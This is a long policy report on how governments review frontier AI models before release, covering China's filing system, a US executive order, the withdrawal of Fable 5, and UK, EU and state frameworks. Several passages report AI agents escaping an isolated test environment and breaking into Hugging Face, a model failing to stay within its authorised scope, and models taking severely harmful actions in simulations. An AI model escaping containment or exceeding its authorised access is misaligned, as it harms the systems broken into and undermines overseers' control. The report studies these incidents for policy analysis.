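Since then, filing has become more routine. The CAC accepted more services in 2025 than in all previous years combined. Vendors on the shopping site Taobao offer to write the documents, and one offers to do it in 15 working days. In August 2024, the CAC's head promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. The promise fit the wider policy of the time. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes 2022 to early 2025 as a period when the government loosened its control of AI to help the economy.

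The view that filing is routine seems right for large developers. DeepSeek or Alibaba waits once for a model family and can then release new versions as fast as it likes. A newcomer faces the whole delay when it has the least money. Registration reduces the delay, but only for newcomers willing to use an existing model without changing it.

### What the review leaves out

The list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, or a model evading human control, which are among the main concerns of US government testers. The items on terrorism, national security and illegal content would cover some dangerous answers. But counting bad answers to a fixed set of questions doesn't measure how much a model could help a determined expert.

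According to ChinaTalk, Chinese regulators rarely emphasise such dangers and have hardly reacted when leading models did poorly on tests for them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on a large AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, found that the authorities still focused mainly on information security and content. Developers there generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Some voluntarily do more. Zhipu, for instance, has said that it uses the internet company NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release.

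The political tests also make it harder to judge how thorough the review is. The CAC would consider a chatbot defective if it explained what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, though most users would not. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) objects that political requirements increasingly shape the design of the systems. A strict review of this kind may make a model comply more closely with the state's demands without making it any safer for users.

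Recent changes have mostly extended the rules to more kinds of product. In spring 2026 the government issued measures on ethics review and an opinion on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July, and seven services that run directly on phones completed filing that month. A general AI law is on the legislature's work plan, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

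Enforcement after launch has grown too. In July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is about ten times the number of services and products that had been filed or registered by the end of April. The gap suggests that many products reach the public without going through the CAC, although some of the 14,000 may not have needed to file and others may have broken the rules after passing review.

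## Frontier models in the United States: government access before release

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary government review for models unusually good at hacking. The order was a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April as exceptionally skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. By the end of June, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to switch off two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the broad launch of one of its own.

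### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days from 2 June to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access to the models.

Suppose a company is training a model that seems very good at finding software flaws. Under the order, the company can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials run the classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, decides. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A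 bank or a power company could then use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before the model's public release.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. The order also doesn't define "trusted partners", according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. Because the tests are classified, the law firm expects that developers will have to ask the government whether their models are covered.

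On paper, the order provides only for voluntary access, because nothing in this part of it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A draft of the order asked for access up to 90 days before public release. Companies argued that this would slow them down, and the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Their objection had some merit, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview on 26 June and began rolling out its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, 69 days later, on 3 September. A 90-day review of Astra would have had to start before the GPT-5.6 preview was released.

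### How the agencies share the work

The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They must consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department. But only the NSA director can designate a model as covered, so that step is single-body review.

The order doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. It requires the lead agencies only to consult CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's own testing depends on separate voluntary arrangements. Under President Biden, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the centre, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

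By late June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for voluntary government review, and the administration was pressing Meta to join them. The blogger thezvi attributes this to The New York Times in *The Once And Future Fable #4*. The order's framework was not due for more than another month. It isn't public how these voluntary reviews and the framework fit together, or whether a model that the NSA is testing also goes to CAISI.

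The Commerce Department has a minor part in the order, but it also runs export controls, which the administration used against Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The suspension covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals.

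The two models share a base but have different safeguards. Mythos, which Anthropic never released to the public, would write a working attack on request. Anthropic had retrained Fable, the public version, to refuse such requests, and a separate program cut off conversations that looked malicious. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, described these differences to Hendrix. He had organised an open letter from security experts asking the government to lift the ban, on the grounds that models of this class are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. If that is right, the ban took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use similar ones. (Stamos works for an AI security company, so he has an interest in the outcome.)

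Mythos came back first, and by about 1 July more than 100 institutions could use it again while the public still had no access to Fable (thezvi, *The Once And Future Fable #5*). De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts 19 days for the shutdown, and others count 18. Both fit a return on 1 July, which is 19 days after 12 June, with 18 full days in between. They would also fit a return on 30 June if the higher count includes both the first and last days.

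Fable was already on the market, so this was a withdrawal rather than a pre-release review. Anthropic could not have avoided it by following the order's framework, because it was not due until 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

The ban also suggests poor coordination within the government. According to thezvi, the NSA lost its own access to Mythos because of the ban. If so, one department cut off the agency that the president had just put in charge of testing such models. The ban did not stop Anthropic from developing stronger models either. thezvi passes on a report that a more capable version of Mythos finished training while the public was waiting for Fable.

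### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it gave a small group of partners access that day and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked for this after seeing the company's plans and the models' capabilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news".

On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

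Thirteen days is much shorter than the median of 162 days for an AI medical device at the FDA, or the two to five months that Qian estimates for a Chinese filing. But it excludes the time that officials spent on GPT-5.6 before the preview, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The whole wait also came after the partners had received the model, when the order sets no time limit, so a request for 13 weeks would have been just as compatible with the text.

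### Later models and companies' own delays

CBS News reported in September that Altman has said OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the government, but it did not give the length of the review. Under the framework, companies don't have to disclose the results or even whether they took part. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an average wait the way they can for American medical devices.

Companies chose some of the longest delays themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused some internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Reuters had reported in September that OpenAI was shelving the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

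| Model | Delay | Who decided | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn from the public on 12 June | Commerce Department | 18 or 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview instead of a broad launch | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Government review, according to Altman | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release shelved | OpenAI | Still on hold on 18 November |

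OpenAI now requires two internal safety checks that do not count as pre-release review: one before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to customers. Its internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Company and government delays can be hard to separate. A developer that expects officials to object may hold a model back before they say anything, as Google may have done with Bard in Europe. The two kinds of delay can also overlap. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Astra came out in early September. Even if the dates of Astra's government review were public, they might not show whether the review delayed anything.

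### How thorough the review is

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, an official told CBS News for *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. (In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute.)

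The public text shows that the order covers only hacking, so a model could give dangerous help with a biological weapon and still fall outside the definition of a covered frontier model.

An incident in July exposed another gap. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. One of the two models behind the agents was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). The government had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release days before the attack.

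This doesn't prove that the reviewers missed something, since they may have measured the model's hacking ability correctly and decided that the safeguards on the public version were good enough. But the other model was unreleased, so a check shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Public information about the incident comes largely from OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

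CAISI used to publish assessments of models. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told it to stop, according to De Mooy, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre has also become weaker. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April the administration hired and fired a director within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now also serves as acting director.

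The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether a finding had been changed.

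The NSA, a far larger agency than CAISSI, makes the decision on covered models, so CAISSI's small budget doesn't show that the whole review is weak. CAISSI also still produces useful work. In October its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A test of hacking ability alone would miss this finding about safeguards.

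Scale keeps DualChem's questions private because developers' models can learn the answers to widely available tests. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules. China, for example, publishes its list of risks and its pass marks but not its officials' test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

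### The exemption for cheaper models

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt "lower-cost AI software". This would probably exempt most open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they tend to be cheap. But a very capable open-weight model from an American company might still count as a top product.

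An exemption like this allows regulatory arbitrage. A developer whose model falls just below the top tier could publish the weights without any review, and users could then retrain the model to remove its refusals and use it for hacking. The government could also do much less about this misuse afterwards. The Commerce Department could stop people from using Fable within hours because Anthropic controlled access to it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, but thinks export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points.

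The case for the exemption is that American reviewers can't check the most widely used open-weight models before release. Developers who want a model they can run themselves increasingly start with Qwen or DeepSeek, both Chinese, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Reviewing only the American alternatives could push more users towards the Chinese ones. It could also burden small developers whose models add little to what attackers can already download.

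That argument is strongest for models well behind the frontier. It is much weaker for an American open-weight model that matches the best Chinese ones, because its release would add another powerful tool that nobody can withdraw. The Manhattan Institute proposes independent risk evaluations before such releases. Under its plan, leading laboratories that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, told a panel in September that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models".

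### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration has built a licensing system without authority from Congress. In his view, the administration now sets the standards for new models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public may have them. Anthropic's shutdown showed other companies what could happen if they refused, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request that it plainly disliked. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

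Conner's description fits GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for approval. But both of his main examples come from before the framework existed, so they are better evidence of what the administration can do through pressure than of how the framework works. If a company releases a covered model without submitting it, the government's reaction will be a much better test.

Conner also worries about favouritism. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it wanted to label a "supply chain risk", and it treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. The difference in treatment is suspicious but does not prove favouritism, because Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial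 review.

De Mooy is less concerned with whether to call this licensing. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and asks whether the process has rules. The order's text answers her five questions only in part:

| De Mooy's question | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Classified tests of hacking ability and a decision by the NSA director |
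| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model, with no limit afterwards |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the developer and the government choose, with no published criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | No appeal, and no right that a developer can enforce in court |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything |

She suggests borrowing from export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. A similar public threshold would let AI developers know before they finish training whether to expect a review. It could be based on computing power, which is easy to measure, but developers can stay just below the threshold or improve a model cheaply after training. She therefore wants to combine a computing threshold with tests of what models can do.

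De Mooy also proposes that developers be free to launch a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This resembles the 1938 drug law and has the same weakness, since a reviewer that missed the deadline would lose its veto. Without such a rule, however, a launch could be delayed indefinitely without anyone having to justify the delay.

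The secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials briefed only a few firms on the framework and mostly left out open-source developers. A small company can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen, and Semafor reported industry concerns that firms without a briefing might not opt in. Early access is also an advantage, which about 100 organisations had by August, by De Mooy's count, and their competitors couldn't find out how to join them. However, the only known interventions delayed two of the biggest developers, and the reported exemption would cover many smaller ones.

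The White House didn't answer Semafor's request for its reasons, so the administration's case has to come mainly from the order. In it, the administration promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and distribute fixes. On this view, early access is more for using a model to repair important systems before attackers can use it than for judging the model.

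A columnist at Semafor offers a similar partial defence. Because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, the columnist argues, the secret framework may contain little that would help the public. Its main value would be a head start for the government in cyber defence and attack, which any government would want to keep private. This explains well why test results and software flaws are kept secret, but not why a developer shouldn't know how long a review can last or how to appeal.

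### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). Days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

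Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
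| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord's controls on unexpected access address the risk from what models do by themselves, as at Hugging Face. The order largely misses this risk because its tests measure how good models are at hacking. The controls could also catch problems earlier if companies apply them during training as well as after release.

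But each company will hire its own auditor, which will give auditors, like Europe's notified bodies, a commercial reason to be lenient. They will also have less power than notified bodies, because no milestone requires a company to wait for an auditor's approval before a release. That could change if the White House makes the accord binding. It was considering doing so when the companies signed, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

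## Frontier models under several authorities: Britain, the EU and American states

A developer that releases a frontier model worldwide has to deal with more than the reviewers in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) may test the model, the European Commission's AI Office expects a report on it, and California, New York and Illinois have adopted frontier-model laws. Each authority acts only for its own territory, but developers usually release the same model everywhere, so one product has to meet all the requirements at once, as under cumulative review. The burden is much lighter, though, because the developer needs approval from hardly any of these authorities.

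### What a developer owes for one release

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and plans to release it everywhere in early 2027. (Lawmakers use the number of training operations as a rough guide to a model's capability because a developer can calculate it before testing the model.) The table shows what each authority would expect. Most of the entries come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

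| Authority | Trigger | What the developer provides | When | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer's agreement | Access to the model for testing | Before or after release | No |
| EU AI Office | At least 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Office | Documentation, a model report under the code of practice, incident reports | Model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict market access |
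| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Published safety framework, incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier models as the act defines them | Safety framework, outside evaluation, incident reports | Incidents within 15 days | No approval step |

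A safety framework describes how the company tests its models, limits their risks and protects them from theft. The company chooses its own methods but must then follow the framework it has published. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires developers to use an outside evaluator.

Earlier proposals in California and New York could have stopped a release, but the laws both states enacted mostly require disclosure. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that barred companies from deploying models with an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a text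 much closer to California's enacted law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026).

### The European duties

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every developer must document its model, tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the top tier in the table, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks.

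The Act describes these extra duties only broadly, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 with more specific measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed it. Under the code, a company sends the AI Office a model report that sets out the risks it found, how it tested for them and why it considers them acceptable. The company doesn't have to wait for a response before launching the model.

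The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Those powers could make the regime stricter than disclosure alone, but only if the Commission uses them on a particular model.

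The Commission began by sending requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August, and in October it was still reviewing their answers on safety and security, the news site Arab48 reported. The requests don't imply that any of the companies broke the rules.

The European rules also cover some models that the American government review would miss. A developer that publishes its weights under an open licence is still subject to the systemic-risk duties, while the reported American exemption for cheaper software would exclude most such models from review. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also apply to models a company never releases to the public. California's and New York's laws cover internal use too. Covering unreleased models matters because one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging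 Face had not been released.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, by CSIS's count. On those figures, the top European tier covers around 18 models and the Californian law covers three. The real numbers are probably higher, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used and the three models above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all predate the ones that caused alarm in 2026.

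### Does a second reviewer find anything new?

A second reviewer adds most when it has its own information, but the American states mostly depend on what the developer gives them. California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its own framework, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) by ARI, an advocacy group. ARI expects enforcement to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Phillips-Robins and Singer favour these laws but find it unclear what officials are meant to do with the reports they receive. If California, New York and Illinois all read the same framework, they could miss the same omission, as California's two robotaxi regulators did with Cruise.

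*Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report with Singer again as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future rules. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design the safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence. Gathering evidence is a reasonable aim for a first law, though the report accepts that California needs to get better at evaluating what it receives.

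UK AISI runs its own tests. It had examined more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One was OpenAI's o1, which was built to reason at length before answering. In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, the forerunner of CAISI, tested o1 together before release. They tested its abilities in hacking, biology and software development and compared it with earlier models. Overall, o1 did about as well as the best of these, but it solved some cryptography problems that none of the others had. The institutes shared the work but each kept its own tests, which can save time without making the second review a duplicate of the first.

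Microsoft's May 2026 agreements with the two institutes may follow the same logic. *Microsoft signs UK AISI + US CAISI* (2026), in the newsletter Superintelligence, reports that the company signed both on the same day and that the British agreement was deliberately broader.

In one of AISI's 2026 evaluations, a person had to reject code that an Anthropic model had produced. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm and that AISI said the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some outside tests of hacking ability and tightened its containment and monitoring. The evaluation itself created a risk, so every additional reviewer that tests a model's hacking ability needs equally good containment.

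It is harder to judge how often AISI finds a problem that the developer has missed or left out. A minister wrote in January that the British government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That makes it difficult for outsiders to tell how long the institute had access to a model, or to compare its results with the developer's.

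Reviewers can also add scrutiny by looking for different dangers. The American order covers only hacking. The state laws also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that is unusually good at manipulating people might therefore concern only EU reviewers.

CSIS points out that many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped to shape all the remaining frameworks, which helps explain why they overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group on the code and co-wrote the Californian report that shaped SB 53. Shared authorship makes it easier for developers to comply with all the frameworks, but it should worry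 anyone who hopes for independent reviewers, because a danger these experts overlooked is likely to be missing from every framework.

### Access without power, and power without access

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. But AISI's lack of power may be one reason developers give it early access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

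Fear of a regulator can't fully explain why ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited longer than AISI for access to Mythos, because ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act. Anthropic gave AISI access in April 2026. ENISA got it five months after the announcement, and more than three months after Anthropic had agreed in principle, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the September release. By then, members of the European Parliament had been demanding access for months and the Commission's new powers had taken effect, either of which may have helped.

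Under the code of practice, companies should also give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI points out that the code doesn't define the term. A company could let one evaluator question the public version for a few days and another examine the model without its safeguards for a month, and describe both as appropriate access.

### American limits on sharing with Britain

In September 2026, it emerged that a White House request was behind reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from AISI. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to let the American government test their newest models first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,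 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In practice the policy was uneven. AISI tested Astra before its release. It also tested Mythos 5, but it didn't get the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, but the same was true of Mythos 5 when AISI tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

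A British test might have checked a finding from Anthropic's own assessment. The company found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It cautioned that these simulations don't predict how the models behave in real use. A second tester should try to repeat a large improvement like this, because the company that measured it also benefits from it.

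Putting the American test first also means the two reviews run one after the other. If each institute needs three weeks, they finish in six weeks instead of the three they would need in parallel. A reviewer with a veto could make the developer wait for the second test. AISI has no veto, so a developer in a hurry would launch after three weeks, and the British would start testing a product already on sale.

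In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by the United States after British lobbying. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident the tests would go ahead but warned that a country that depends on others' technology can't assume such an arrangement is permanent.

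He has reason to be careful, because the unpublished American framework may restrict sharing with foreign governments. The public order lets the US government see a covered model before any other "trusted partner", a term that could include an allied government. In August several senators asked the administration to explain its standards for limiting the release, export and foreign use of models. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

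### Whether the division delays releases

None of the five regimes in the table sets a waiting period. A developer may need months to write its framework and evaluate its model, but it can do that work during training and launch without waiting for the authorities to reply. Division among these authorities therefore can't delay a launch the way it delayed Tesla's in Europe, where a missing vote kept the software off the roads.

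Documented cases of these rules delaying a frontier model's arrival in the EU, Britain or an American state are hard to find. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a study in which 11% of advanced model releases reached Europe later than the United States or were blocked in Europe, but the study attributed this to data protection law. Press reports named the AI Act among the reasons for the late arrival of Meta's assistant. But the assistant launched in March 2025, five months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, so the Act could have contributed only if Meta was preparing early or worried about other parts of the law.

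The lack of cases is weak evidence so far. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, New York's law starts in January, and a company can delay a launch without giving a reason. The loss of Fable 5 in June doesn't count as a case, because an American export control caused it.

Outside evaluation is the requirement most likely to cause a queue, as certification did for medical devices. The European code requires it unless a developer's model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators. Under the code, a shortage of evaluators would therefore let developers launch on time with less scrutiny, rather than make them wait as device makers did when there were too few notified bodies. Illinois made outside evaluation a firm obligation, so its law will be a better test of whether there are enough evaluators.

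### The patchwork argument

Technology companies complain more about having to follow a patchwork of these laws than about any one of them. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of that estimate is extra tax revenue, which Wagener expects because companies would adopt AI faster without state laws, so the total doesn't measure what compliance costs. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the result depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slow adoption by less than CCIA assumes, most of the benefit disappears. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted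 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and very few of those dealt with frontier models.

At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't solve that problem by following the stricter law, because each is stricter about something different. Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Neither point applies well to the frontier laws, because they mostly require the same documents and their strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

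Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that RAISE copies much of SB 53 word for word, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and of the incidents companies must report, and uses the same size thresholds. They conclude that developers don't yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of a federal override predicted.

The remaining differences are manageable. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies as a result, New York requires a report within 72 hours, the European code allows ten days, and California and Illinois allow 15. According to CSIS, all three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer that writes one thorough report within 72 hours can adapt it for the other authorities, so in practice the strictest deadline governs and the others add some paperwork.

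Future laws could diverge more. RAISE creates an office that can add transparency requirements through regulation. A Michigan bill would cover some models that cost as little as $5 million to train. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds but added a child protection plan for large chatbots. The White House called it "unfixable" in February, and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

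Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and CSIS broadly agrees. In its comparison, the heaviest proposals failed, and the more modest ones, which resemble what leading companies already do, became law. This supports the claim that the states haven't overburdened developers. But a law that mainly requires companies to follow their own practices may change little at the weaker ones. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

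### Federal preemption and mutual recognition

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Trump administration and its allies have tried several routes to it since 2025:

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Order 14365, which created a task force to sue states and cut some broadband funding | Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled |
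| March 2026 | White House request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No statute |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected |
| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission that conflicting state laws give way | Critics dispute its authority |
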